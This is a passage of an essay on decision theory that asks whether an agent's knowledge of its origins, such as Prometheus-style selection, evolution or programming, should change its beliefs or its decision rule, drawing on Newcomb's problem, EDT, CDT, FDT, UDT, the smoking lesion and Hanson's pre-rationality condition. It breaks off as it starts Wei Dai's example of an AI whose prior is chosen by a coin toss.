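# Whether facts about an agent's origins belong in its beliefs or in its decision theory

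## The question and the ideas it depends on

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. In the standard account, an agent has beliefs about the world, a ranking of outcomes by how much it values them, and a decision rule that turns these beliefs and values into a choice. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s over which rule is right. A narrower argument, mostly from the past two decades, concerns agents who know something about their origins, such as that they were produced by natural selection, by a designer who predicted their choices, or by training. An agent might simply believe these facts, as it believes other facts about the world. Or the facts might bear on the decision rule itself, so that agents with different histories should choose differently even when they face the same options with the same payoffs.

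*You're in Newcomb's Box* (HonoredB, 2011) presents the issue in its simplest form. This pseudonymous post on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the debate took place, imagines a person in front of two boxes with $100 in each. She may take both boxes or only Box B, she keeps whatever she takes, and the choice has no other consequences. Before she chooses, a trustworthy being called Omega tells her how she came to exist. A god named Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos, and for each one he guessed how the resulting person would act in exactly this situation. If he guessed that she would take only Box B, he created the embryo and implanted it in a woman; if not, he left the blueprint unused. His guesses were very accurate, though not perfect. Should she take both boxes, or only Box B?

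Omega has hidden nothing from the agent. She knows that she exists, and she can compare $200 with $100. But a person inclined to take the $200 would very probably never have existed.

She might put what Omega told her in any of three places. The first is her world model, which is her probabilities over how things are, including how she came to exist. She would then think it more likely that she is the kind of person who takes one box, but would go on choosing by the same rule as before. The second is her utility function, the numerical measure of how much she values each outcome. She would then give weight to having existed at all, or perhaps just to leaving Box A alone, and would weigh that against the extra $100. The third is her decision rule. She would then choose as though Prometheus's guess still depended on what she does.

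The replies HonoredB expected from readers divide in much the same way. Some would take both boxes because they know they exist no matter what, some would stop to ask whether they mind never having existed, as distinct from minding death, and others would cheerfully take one box, "logic-ing themselves into existence". In the second half of the essay, HonoredB replaces Prometheus, who was only a stand-in, with natural selection, and argues that anyone who takes one box seems bound to favour having more descendants too. HonoredB disliked this conclusion enough to beg readers for a refutation.

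### Expected utility, priors and policies

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that a rational agent maximizes expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent lists its possible outcomes, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, and adds up the results. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) gives the example of an act with a nine-in-ten chance of bringing some benefit B and a one-in-ten chance of losing a benefit twice as great. The act's expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B.

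The probabilities have to start somewhere. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it has before it takes in any evidence. When evidence comes in, the agent conditionalizes, which means that it drops every possibility the evidence excludes and rescales the rest so that they again sum to one. After learning E, its probability for a hypothesis H becomes

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white. The probability that the first ball out is red is 1/2, and once a red ball has come out, the probability that the next is red falls to 4/9.

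A policy is a plan that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. For someone betting on the urn, a policy would fix a bet for every possible sequence of draws, including those that will never occur. In ordinary cases, an agent that settles on the best policy in advance does the same things as one that conditionalizes as it goes along and picks the best act at each step. The two procedures can lead to different acts when somebody else has acted on a prediction of what the agent would do.

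### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case of this kind divided the field. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick presented it to his colleagues in 1969 (Yudkowsky 2010, *Timeless Decision Theory*). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives the following version with exact odds. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in Box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave Box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take only Box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

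Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the rival formulas so that they differ in a single term:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

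CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

The sum runs over the possible states of the world s, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a when the state is s. In the evidential formula, the agent conditionalizes on the act. She supposes she has learned that she did a, and updates her probabilities for everything connected with it, past or future. The "do" in the causal formula, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. The agent imagines her act being set to a from outside, updates her probabilities for the act's effects, and leaves all her other probabilities unchanged.

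Let dollars stand for utility, and let Box B be either full or empty. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing at this point, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same odds two pages later.) At these payoffs, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

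For an agent who follows CDT, the predictor's accuracy does not affect the choice. Her act cannot change what is in the boxes, so the probability that Box B is full has the same value p whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both boxes and almost always finds Box B empty. Causal theorists do not think this result shows that she chose irrationally. They say the predictor has decided to reward irrational people, and a rational person can only choose the better of the options she has. Evidential theorists reply that one-boxers almost always leave with the million.

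Newcomb's problem already contains a small fact about the agent's past, since somebody modelled her and acted on the model. Prometheus did the same, but his prediction determined whether the agent would exist at all. His case is therefore closer to a variant with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher. The predictor fills Box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave Box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent looks and sees the million in Box B.

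Followers of CDT and of EDT now agree, and both take $1,001,000 over $1,000,000. The causal reasoning has not changed, but the evidential reasoning has, because seeing the money screens off the box's contents from the agent's act. Once she has seen that the box is full, the probability that it is full is 1 whichever choice she makes. As HonoredB points out, existence plays the part of the visible million in the Prometheus problem. An agent who reasons in either of these ways will therefore take the $200.

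Parfit had described a case with the same structure long before. A man's car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and he offers the only other driver a great reward, payable on arrival, to take him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the hitchhiker is dying, rescue is worth $1,000,000 to her, the fare is $1,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The question is whether she should pay once she is safely in the city and standing near a cash machine. Followers of CDT and EDT would not pay, so they seldom reach the city.

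Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is exactly equivalent to leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent-box problem. Yet many people who feel that the hitchhiker should pay also feel that the agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people judge the cases differently because the desert makes death vivid and refusing to pay a rescuer looks like a betrayal. If so, intuitions about either case are weak evidence, including those that favour paying.

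### Two theories built for predictors

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to deal with such cases. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is carried out, whether in her own head or in a predictor's model of her. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both depend on the same arithmetic, though neither causes the other's result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and FDT differs from CDT by taking it into account. When the agent in Newcomb's problem imagines two-boxing, she imagines the prediction changing too, so she gets the same expected payoffs as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. FDT differs from EDT by ignoring correlations of any other kind. If a lesion causes both a taste for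 smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, then smoking is evidence of cancer, and on the usual reading an agent who follows EDT abstains. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so an agent who follows FDT smokes. FDT requires the agent to reason about what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output, and, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do that.

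Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older and departs from EDT and CDT at an earlier step, where the agent conditionalizes on what she has observed. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) described an algorithm that weighs the consequences of giving a certain output on a certain input, across all the ways the world might be, without ever explicitly updating its probabilities on having received that input. In the form set out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011), the algorithm computes the expected utility of every possible policy, or mapping from inputs to outputs, before any input arrives. It finds the best policy and from then on only looks up the answer. An agent that leaves out the update can still respond sensibly to evidence. Dai showed that for an urn like the one above, the policy that scores best on average predicts red with probability 1/2 at first and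 4/9 after one red ball, just as a conditionalizing agent would.

The results differ in the case of the transparent boxes. The policy of taking one box if the million is there and both if it is not is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, calculated from the prior, before anyone has seen into Box B. Taking both boxes in either event is worth $11,000. An agent who follows UDT therefore leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million, pays the driver, and, if she cares enough about having existed, takes only Box B from Prometheus. An agent who follows FDT does the same. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory, and the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also has the agent choose among policies.

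### What caused the rule, what to build, and what to choose

Arguments about an agent's origins can easily confuse three questions: what caused the agent to have its decision rule, which rule a designer should build into an agent, and what it is rational for the agent to choose now that its history is in the past and the boxes are in front of it.

Omega's story bears on the causal question, but even there the evidence it provides is limited. Prometheus sorted the blueprints by the act he expected, regardless of the reasoning behind it. A person might leave Box A behind because she follows UDT, because she is terrified of Box A, or because she is confused about causes, and he would have created her in any of these cases. She can therefore infer something about what she is likely to do from having passed his test, but rather little about her decision rule.

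The answer to the designer's question depends on what the agent will encounter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, agrees that it makes sense to ask what rule an engineer should choose for an agent meant to gain the most utility over its lifetime. But in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) he denies that the answer must be FDT, because someone might punish agents specifically for using it. He also points out that an engineer can change the agent's utility function instead of its decision rule. Suppose two prisoners reason identically. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. If she instead cares as much about the other prisoner's sentence as her own, she wants to minimize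 the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Silence is then never worse than confessing and sometimes better, even though she still follows CDT. A designer or a long process of selection that favoured cooperative agents could have produced them this way.

Even within a single theory, the best choice now may differ from the one a designer would want the agent to make. Yudkowsky observes that a causal theorist who could irrevocably commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined her would do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill the box. If she faces the boxes without having committed, she takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious defect. They hold that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, and that a theory whose followers should, by its own standards,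 abandon it at the first opportunity is a poor candidate for the theory of rational choice.

Parfit sees no defect in the corresponding feature of the self-interest theory, which holds that each person's supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. According to that theory, the most rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, but it is irrational to acquire or keep that disposition when having it would make one's life go worse. Parfit finds no contradiction here, because the theory's aim is a good life, and being rational is at most a part of that or a means to it. Schwarz argues similarly about a man who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. It may be true that a man known to refuse would probably never have been threatened, but this man has already been threatened, so avoiding the threat is no longer an option.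 Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and that seems right. The precommitment argument persuades only someone who already thinks that if it is rational to adopt a plan, it is rational to carry out each act in it.

An argument from what caused a decision rule to what an agent should choose also needs a further premise. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only agents who pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. If such a predictor had decided who got to exist, the world would be full of agents who choose alphabetically, but their numbers would give nobody a reason to choose that way. Yudkowsky and Soares set the case aside as unfair because it rewards a way of deciding, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision. Prometheus is also fair by that standard, since he cared only about which boxes a person would take.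 But the fairness of his test doesn't settle whether a person who has already passed it has any reason to give up $100.

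## The view that origins are ordinary evidence

The most conservative response to Omega's story is for the agent to believe it, work out what follows, and keep choosing by the same rule as before. Origin facts, meaning facts about the process that produced an agent, would then be part of her world model, like everything else she believes. They could matter a great deal, but only by changing how probable she finds different ways the world might be.

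### Where an origin story belongs

In a 1954 book on which much of modern decision theory builds, the statistician Leonard Savage divided every problem of choice into acts, states and consequences. The agent picks an act, the state is whatever lies outside her control, and the two together fix a consequence. She is uncertain only about states and, as Huttegger notes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), assigns no probabilities to her own acts. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey later treated acts and states alike, as propositions, so that an act could be evidence about a state. EDT grew out of this framework, which still needs something like Savage's division. Skyrms points out in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) that applying the framework to an actual choice requires picking out the propositions the agent can make true if she pleases, which takes causal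 judgement.

The proposition that Prometheus approved the agent's blueprint is a state, because it could have been false and nothing she does in front of the boxes can cause it to be true or false. The decision rule has to apply to people Prometheus made, people he had nothing to do with, and people who don't know where they came from. These people should have different beliefs, and a general theory of choice can account for the differences between them in those beliefs while using the same rule for everyone.

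Suppose Omega later tells the agent that it read from the wrong file and the blueprint was her neighbour's. If she kept the original story in her world model, she only has to conditionalize on the correction. But if she rewrote her decision rule to suit the story, she now needs a further procedure for deciding when to change it back. That procedure would have to weigh evidence about her past, which was already the function of her world model.

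This argument counts against writing one agent's history into a decision rule, but not against a general rule that handles predicted or selected agents in a special way. FDT is as general a rule as CDT. It includes no facts about any particular agent's history, and an agent who follows it also keeps Omega's story among her beliefs.

Defenders of the view can argue against that too by appealing to the principle of total evidence, which requires an agent's probabilities to reflect everything she knows. Huttegger reports that the philosopher James Joyce applies a similar requirement to choice, on which a decision is fully rational only if the agent makes it from a maximally informed state of mind. Under the principle of total evidence, she may not ignore Omega's story or the fact that she exists. An agent who follows UDT in effect ignores her own existence when she picks her policy from the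 prior.

### An inherited fear

A woman has feared snakes since childhood, although no snake has ever hurt her. She has read that natural selection gave people this fear, and she wonders what she can infer from it about the long grass behind her house.

Let D be the hypothesis that snakes were a serious danger to her distant ancestors, and let F be the fact that people readily come to fear snakes. Suppose she starts at even odds on D, leaving aside whether the source of such a prior should constrain it. Suppose also that she gives F a probability of 0.8 if D is true and 0.2 if D is false. (All the figures here are illustrative.) Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, then gives

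P(D | F) = P(F | D) × P(D) / P(F) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8.

The fear is fairly good evidence about her ancestors' surroundings, but she needs a second step to draw a conclusion about the grass behind her house. Let N be the hypothesis that dangerous snakes live there, and suppose that the fear affects the probability of N only through D. If she lives in the same sort of country as her ancestors did, N might have a probability of 0.9 if D is true and 0.1 if D is false. The fear then raises her probability for N from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If she lives in a suburb far from that country, the two conditional probabilities might be 0.06 and 0.04, and the fear raises her probability for N only from 0.05 to 0.056.

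In general, the fear raises her probability for N by

[P(D | F) − P(D)] × [P(N | D) − P(N | not D)].

The first bracket measures how strong the fear is as evidence about the ancestral environment, and it is 0.3 wherever she lives. The second measures how closely the present environment follows the ancestral one, and it falls from 0.8 in the old country to 0.02 in the suburb. If conditions had changed so much that the present no longer depended on the past, the second bracket would be zero, and the fear would be no evidence of present danger, however strong it was as evidence about her ancestors' environment. The first bracket can also shrink for biological reasons. If a fear that did its bearers little harm would have spread even where snakes seldom bit anyone, then P(F | not D) might be 0.6, and P(D | F) would fall from 0.8 to about 0.57.

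She can also have the grass searched. Suppose she still lives in the old country, and a careful survey finds no dangerous snakes. This result is twenty times as likely if there are none as if there are some. Her probability that there are dangerous snakes drops from 0.74 to about 0.12. Without the fear it would have dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05, so the fear still raises her probability after the survey, but only a little. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* made the general point that people can learn from their desires what kind of world they inhabit, but that this evidence is fairly weak and other evidence can easily outweigh it.

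Fright is also unpleasant, and she may reasonably accept some inconvenience to avoid it even when she knows the grass is safe. Her dislike of it belongs in her utility function. If she also adopted a more cautious decision rule because selection had favoured caution in her ancestors, she would be counting the same fact twice.

### The Prometheus problem

The same reasoning applies to Prometheus's approval. Suppose he has 1,000 blueprints, half of which would grow into people who take only Box B, and his guesses are right 99% of the time. He creates 495 of the 500 people who would take only Box B and, by mistake, 5 of the 500 who would take both boxes. Of the 500 people who exist, 99% take only Box B, so before the agent starts thinking about the boxes, she should be 99% confident that she will do the same.

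That is a forecast of her choice, and it gives her no reason to make the forecast come true. Let v be the value she places on having existed. She knows that she exists, so the probability of her existence is 1 whichever act she considers. Under both EDT and CDT, taking only Box B is worth v + $100 and taking both boxes is worth v + $200, so she takes both however large v is.

A proposition that already has probability 1 keeps it when the agent conditionalizes on anything else she considers possible. Since she is certain that she exists, taking both boxes can't count as evidence against her existence. It is evidence only that she is one of the five people Prometheus misjudged, which does her no harm. If she left her existence out of the calculation, her act would again be correlated with her creation, and she would again have a reason to leave Box A alone.

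A commenter in the original thread replied to HonoredB's argument that one-boxers must also obey evolution by working through the idea with the agent's parents in place of Prometheus. The calculation begins with an ordinary Newcomb predictor who is right 95% of the time, so one-boxing is worth $950,000 and two-boxing about $51,000. The commenter showed that these figures stay the same if the predictor never examines the player and goes by what the most similar person did, provided that the player matches that person 95% of the time. The commenter then made the similar people the player's parents, and supposed that the player would never have been born unless the parents had one-boxed.

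It is still true that 95% of players will do as their parents did. But the probability that the parents one-boxed, given that the player exists, is 1, and as the commenter put it, "once I exist I know I exist". The million is therefore in the box for every player, and the 5% who take both boxes get an extra $1,000.

Another reader objected that, by the same logic, people should take both boxes in every transparent version of Newcomb's problem. That is correct, and anyone who treats origins as ordinary evidence has to accept it, and also that Parfit's hitchhiker has no reason to pay once he is home. Some people will reject the view because of these conclusions.

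A third participant in the thread used a more extreme case to challenge leaving Box A behind. Suppose Prometheus had created only people he expected to choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. The commenter asked whether those who leave Box A behind would also choose the mutilation, and would personally take the money even if ten thousand others chose mutilation for each person who did not. Most people would surely do the same, but that is consistent with leaving Box A behind. Someone who places a moderate value on having existed could give up $100 for it and still refuse to be mutilated for it.

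The calculation about the parents works because the player's choice was correlated with whether the parents had a child, and the player's existence proves that they did. Existence doesn't reveal which genes a person's parents passed on, so the person's choices might still be evidence about those genes.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Philosophers now often tell the smoking lesion problem with a gene in place of the lesion. The gene separately causes cancer and smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent would mildly enjoy a cigarette, strongly wants not to have cancer, and does not know whether she carries the gene.

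In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half are carriers. Nine in ten carriers feel a strong urge to smoke, as do one in ten non-carriers. Among carriers and non-carriers alike, four in five of those who feel the urge smoke, compared with one in five of those who don't.

| | Smokers who carry the gene | Abstainers who carry the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |
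| People with the urge | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| People without the urge | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Suppose a cigarette is worth 10 units, cancer is worth −1,000, and every carrier gets cancer. An agent who follows EDT and knows only the population-wide figures values smoking at 10 − 740 = −730 and abstaining at −260, so she abstains. An agent who follows CDT smokes, because abstaining can't change her genes. David Lewis complained that EDT recommends managing the news in this way and "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They reply that an agent who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act need only consider the worlds in which she performs it, and should ask how likely each state is in those worlds.

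The tickle defence avoids the quarrel by denying that EDT forbids smoking at all. The agent can feel whether she has the urge. If she has it, her probability of carrying the gene is 90% whether she smokes or not, so smoking is worth −890 and abstaining −900, and she smokes. The urge was bad news, but smoking after it adds nothing to the news. In symbols,

P(gene | smoke, urge) = P(gene | abstain, urge) = P(gene | urge),

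so the urge screens off the gene from the act.

An agent may not always have a convenient urge to consult. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always knows her own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge serves just as well. According to Huttegger, Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act her best option. Once she knows what she believes and wants, her choice gives her no further evidence about the cause. Jeffrey placed the relevant knowledge at the end of deliberation, because people act on their final beliefs and desires, which may differ from the ones they started with. Both philosophers hoped that the argument would also cover Newcomb's problem, so that an agent following EDT would take both boxes.

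If this result holds, it matters a great deal to the question about origins, because genes, designers' plans and training histories are all facts about an agent's origins. If such facts influence choice only through beliefs and desires that the agent knows about, then they have no further bearing on what she should do by the time she acts, and EDT and CDT recommend the same choice.

One participant in HonoredB's thread applied the idea to natural selection. A person who acts virtuously against her inherited drives corresponds to the smoker, and the genes that dispose her to virtue, which made her ancestors slightly less likely to breed, correspond to the lesion. Another added that anyone who follows a mathematical decision theory instead of her instincts should thereby screen off her genes, unless she is genetically predisposed to adopt that theory. A third thought this exception was crucial,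 because the gene in the smoking lesion problem produces a single urge, which the agent can then decide whether to act on, whereas the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem depend on her whole decision process.

### Where the screening breaks down

The tickle defence therefore has to assume both that the gene works through the agent's beliefs and desires and that she knows what these are. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), relies on both assumptions in dealing with medical cases. Schwarz, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* (2021), accepts Ahmed's defence of the first assumption but argues against the second.

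The philosopher Bas van Fraassen challenged the first with a case in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke results in smoking. Ahmed replies that such an agent really chooses only whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. Schwarz agrees, and the reply seems to handle any origin that interferes only after the agent has decided.

The second assumption is harder to defend. Ahmed cites Paul Horwich's argument that an agent without full information about her own probabilities and utilities could not apply a decision theory. Schwarz answers that EDT requires an agent to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and that she might do this reliably while knowing nothing about them. Lewis had earlier granted that the tickle defence works for agents with complete self-knowledge, but objected that decision theory should also guide people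 who can't quite tell how strong their desires are. Huttegger replies that the purpose is to compare the best versions of two theories, and that people's failure to live up to a theory is a separate matter. That is a fair answer about EDT in general, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what her own origins give her reason to do.

How much self-knowledge she needs depends on the stakes. With the figures above, a 1% chance of cancer offsets the pleasure of a cigarette, so abstaining is better news than smoking whenever the act shifts the probability of the gene by more than one percentage point. An agent who knew her urges well but imperfectly could easily still find a correlation that large between her act and the gene.

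Ahmed suggests that the agent would get the missing information by deliberating, since she learns that she wants to smoke as she inclines towards smoking. Schwarz objects that while she is only fairly confident that she will smoke, smoking would still be bad news. It stops being news once she is certain, but by then she has already made up her mind.

Ahmed has another argument, which assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose that under EDT the agent should abstain, and that she knows smoking is bad news and knows that, if she abstained, this would be her reason. By abstaining she would then learn only that she responds to bad news, which is no evidence about her genes. So smoking would not be bad news, which contradicts the supposition.

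Schwarz's counterexample involves a gene that causes a desire for cigarettes so strong that carriers would rather have both cigarettes and cancer than neither. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it, and she can't tell by introspection how strong her desire is. Every carrier smokes, so abstaining would make her confident that she is healthy, and under EDT she should abstain. Ahmed's argument doesn't apply, because she doesn't know whether smoking is bad news by the standard of her own desires. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, and it does require the agent to be remarkably ignorant of her own desires.

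Even an agent with excellent introspection may not reach a decision by deliberating. In a model that Skyrms devised in the 1980s and Huttegger reconstructs, an agent facing Newcomb's problem becomes steadily more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. Let d be how much one-boxing raises her probability that the million is there. With the usual payoffs, one-boxing has the higher value as long as d exceeds 0.001. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, doing so would give her less new evidence about the million, and d shrinks towards zero. When d falls below 0.001, two-boxing has the higher value and she becomes less confident that she will take one box. Unless she was nearly certain of taking both boxes to begin with, she ends up almost sure that she will take one, but never fully decides.

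Huttegger's remedy is to let her keep learning about her own inclinations even while the two acts look equally good. Then d keeps shrinking, and she eventually takes both boxes from almost any starting point. But this works only if her beliefs and desires end up capturing nearly everything her act could reveal. It may fail if she thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions. Huttegger says such an agent does not see herself as acting with "integrity", because she believes that something besides her beliefs, her desires and the rule she endorses affects what she does.

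An agent's origin might shape her deliberation without giving her any urge she could notice. *Did EDT get it right all along?* (Treutlein 2017) describes a case in which Omega flipped a coin and then created the agent. If the coin came up heads, Omega made her so that she would one-box in this situation and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it came up tails, Omega made her a two-boxer and left that box empty. The agent doesn't know how Omega fixed her choice. It may have given her a particular decision theory, or added a single hard-coded rule to an ordinary human brain. She may feel no urge either way, and so have no "tickle" to use as evidence. An agent who follows EDT takes one box, since doing so is proof that the coin came up heads, and an agent who follows CDT takes both, since she can't affect the coin.

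Treutlein thinks that EDT gets this right. A commenter objected with a story about three gurus, who teach CDT, EDT and a theory like FDT respectively. Each guru raises one child from a heads flip and one from a tails flip. Whatever they are taught, the heads child takes one box and gets the million, while the tails child takes both and gets only the thousand. No guru's pupils do better than another's, so one can't credit EDT with the heads children's success. Treutlein answered that Omega would also have arranged which theory each child found convincing, so the theory she accepted would have to match her choice. But then a child who knew which theory she had accepted, and which act it led to, could infer how the coin had landed before choosing. Her choice would give her no further evidence about the coin, and she would have no evidential reason to leave the thousand behind. Treutlein's argument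 therefore needs an agent who cannot infer this from her own reasoning. Even in her case, followers of EDT and CDT both treat the coin as an ordinary fact about the past, to which they assign a probability. They disagree about whether to revise that probability on the supposition that she takes one box.

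## The view that a rational prior must answer to its own origins

The woman who feared snakes started with a probability of 0.5 that snakes had endangered her distant ancestors. Suppose she has a sister who shares the fear and has read the same books, but who started with a probability of 0.2. The calculation that raised the woman's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 raises her sister's from 0.2 to 0.5. Both have handled the evidence correctly, but they still disagree. They then learn that their starting probabilities differed only because they inherited different versions of a gene. Should this change what either of them believes about snakes?

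Anyone who treats origins as ordinary evidence will tell the sisters to conditionalize on the news. But the sisters need priors to do that, and the news is about those priors. An agent can't get her prior from evidence, so it must come from her genes, her upbringing, her programmer or something else that shaped her.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that some of these sources discredit the priors they produce. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006), he describes a person who is convinced that fleas sing and then learns that experimenters physically adjusted her brain to give her odd beliefs. It seems irrational for her to stay convinced. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors* (Hanson 2018), he adds that someone who learned that a brain probe had randomly changed her prior a few minutes ago would probably want to reverse the change. He concludes that a rational agent's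 prior has to fit her beliefs about how she came to have it. This requirement applies to her beliefs and doesn't change her decision rule. An agent who met it would still compare $200 with $100 when facing Prometheus's boxes.

Hanson's interest comes from a dispute among economists over whether rational agents must all have the same prior. The answer affects when people can reasonably disagree. Suppose Ann expects a bridge to cost $10 million, expects Bob to announce a higher estimate next week, and tells him so. If they share a prior, Bob will allow for her warning, and Ann can't still expect his estimate to be higher than hers. Hanson notes that people often do keep expecting such disagreements, both in laboratories and in ordinary life. They can defend this by saying that their priors differ, and Hanson wanted to find out when that defence is available.

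### Pre-priors and the pre-rationality condition

A standard Bayesian model contains a finite set of possible states, a prior over those states for each of N agents, and a record of what each agent knows at each time. The priors are the same in every state, so every agent is certain of everybody's prior, and no agent in the model can think that she had an even chance of inheriting her father's pessimism.

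Hanson therefore embeds the model in a larger one, whose states he calls pre-states. Each pre-state pairs an ordinary state with an assignment of priors (p1, …, pN) to the agents. With two ordinary states, two agents and two possible priors, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 pre-states. An ordinary event E, such as a good harvest, corresponds to all the pre-states in which the harvest is good, whatever priors the agents have.

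The agents themselves still know everyone's priors. For each agent i, Hanson imagines a pre-agent who has beliefs before i has any and does not yet know which priors the agents will have. The pre-agent's probabilities over the larger space are agent i's pre-prior, qi. They express what i considers reasonable to believe about the genetic, cultural or other processes that produced everyone's priors. Different agents may have different pre-priors.

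The pre-rationality condition connects the two levels. It requires the agent's prior to be what her pre-agent would arrive at by conditionalizing on the news of who received which prior:

qi(E | p1, …, pN) = pi(E).

This condition must hold for every assignment of priors that the agent thinks nature might have made, as well as for the actual one. Hanson derives two theorems from it.

Theorem 1: in the pre-prior qi, once pi is given, every event E is independent of everyone else's prior.

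Theorem 2: in the pre-prior qi, every event E depends on the agent's own prior, because qi(E | pi) = pi(E).

Two corollaries follow, in which R and R′ are any two priors that the agent might have received.

Corollary 1: if qi(E | pi = R) = qi(E | pi = R′), then R(E) = R′(E).

Corollary 2: if qi(E | pi = R, pj = R′) = qi(E | pi = R′, pj = R), then R(E) = R′(E).

According to the first corollary, the agent must believe that she would have had a different prior for E only in circumstances where E really was more or less likely. According to the second, if she thinks E would have been just as likely had she and another agent received each other's priors, those priors must agree about E. Each proof is only a substitution into the condition. In the second proof, for instance, the substitution turns the left side of the supposed equality into R(E) and the right side into R′(E).

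Suppose, for example, that a gene for optimism gives its bearer a prior of 0.7 for a good harvest, and a gene for pessimism gives a prior of 0.3. If a brother and sister both satisfy the condition, their pre-priors must include the following probabilities for a good harvest.

| Who received which gene | Sister's pre-prior | Brother's pre-prior |
|---|---|---|
| Both optimism | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Sister optimism, brother pessimism | 0.7 | 0.3 |
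| Sister pessimism, brother optimism | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Both pessimism | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The sister's probabilities depend on her own gene and not on her brother's, so she must think that her gene helps predict the harvest and that his adds no further information. He must think the reverse. If they shared a pre-prior, and so agreed completely about their origins, it would have to give a good harvest a probability of both 0.7 and 0.3 whenever they received different genes. On Hanson's account, people whose priors differ must therefore also disagree about where those priors came from.

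Mendel's rules of inheritance support neither sibling's account. Each child's genes depend on a random draw that works the same way for both siblings and is unrelated to the harvest. A pre-prior that followed these rules would contain the same number in all four rows, and the condition would then require the two genes to produce the same prior. Hanson argues similarly that if two astronomers have the same data but disagree over whether the universe is finite, neither can believe that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whatever the size of the universe. Tracing the priors to culture does not help either, since no standard theory holds that some children are better than others at copying the adults whose beliefs are true. If some children extract more information from what they hear, the difference belongs in their information and not in their priors.

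The argument applies to differences between individuals. Hanson allows a prior to depend on attitudes that are average for the species, so the sisters could both keep a human tendency to expect snakes, but not their differences in that tendency.

The mathematics is undisputed, but critics have questioned whether a rational agent must satisfy the condition and what an agent that doesn't should do.

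### An AI with a randomly chosen prior

In 2009, the year he proposed UDT, Wei Dai worked through a simplified case. A programmer is about to create an AI with beliefs about a single coin, A, which someone will toss after the AI exists. The programmer tosses another coin, B, to choose the AI's prior. If B lands heads, the AI gets an optimistic prior, which assigns a probability of 0.6 to heads on A, and if B lands tails, it gets a pessimistic prior, which assigns 0.4. The two tosses are independent.

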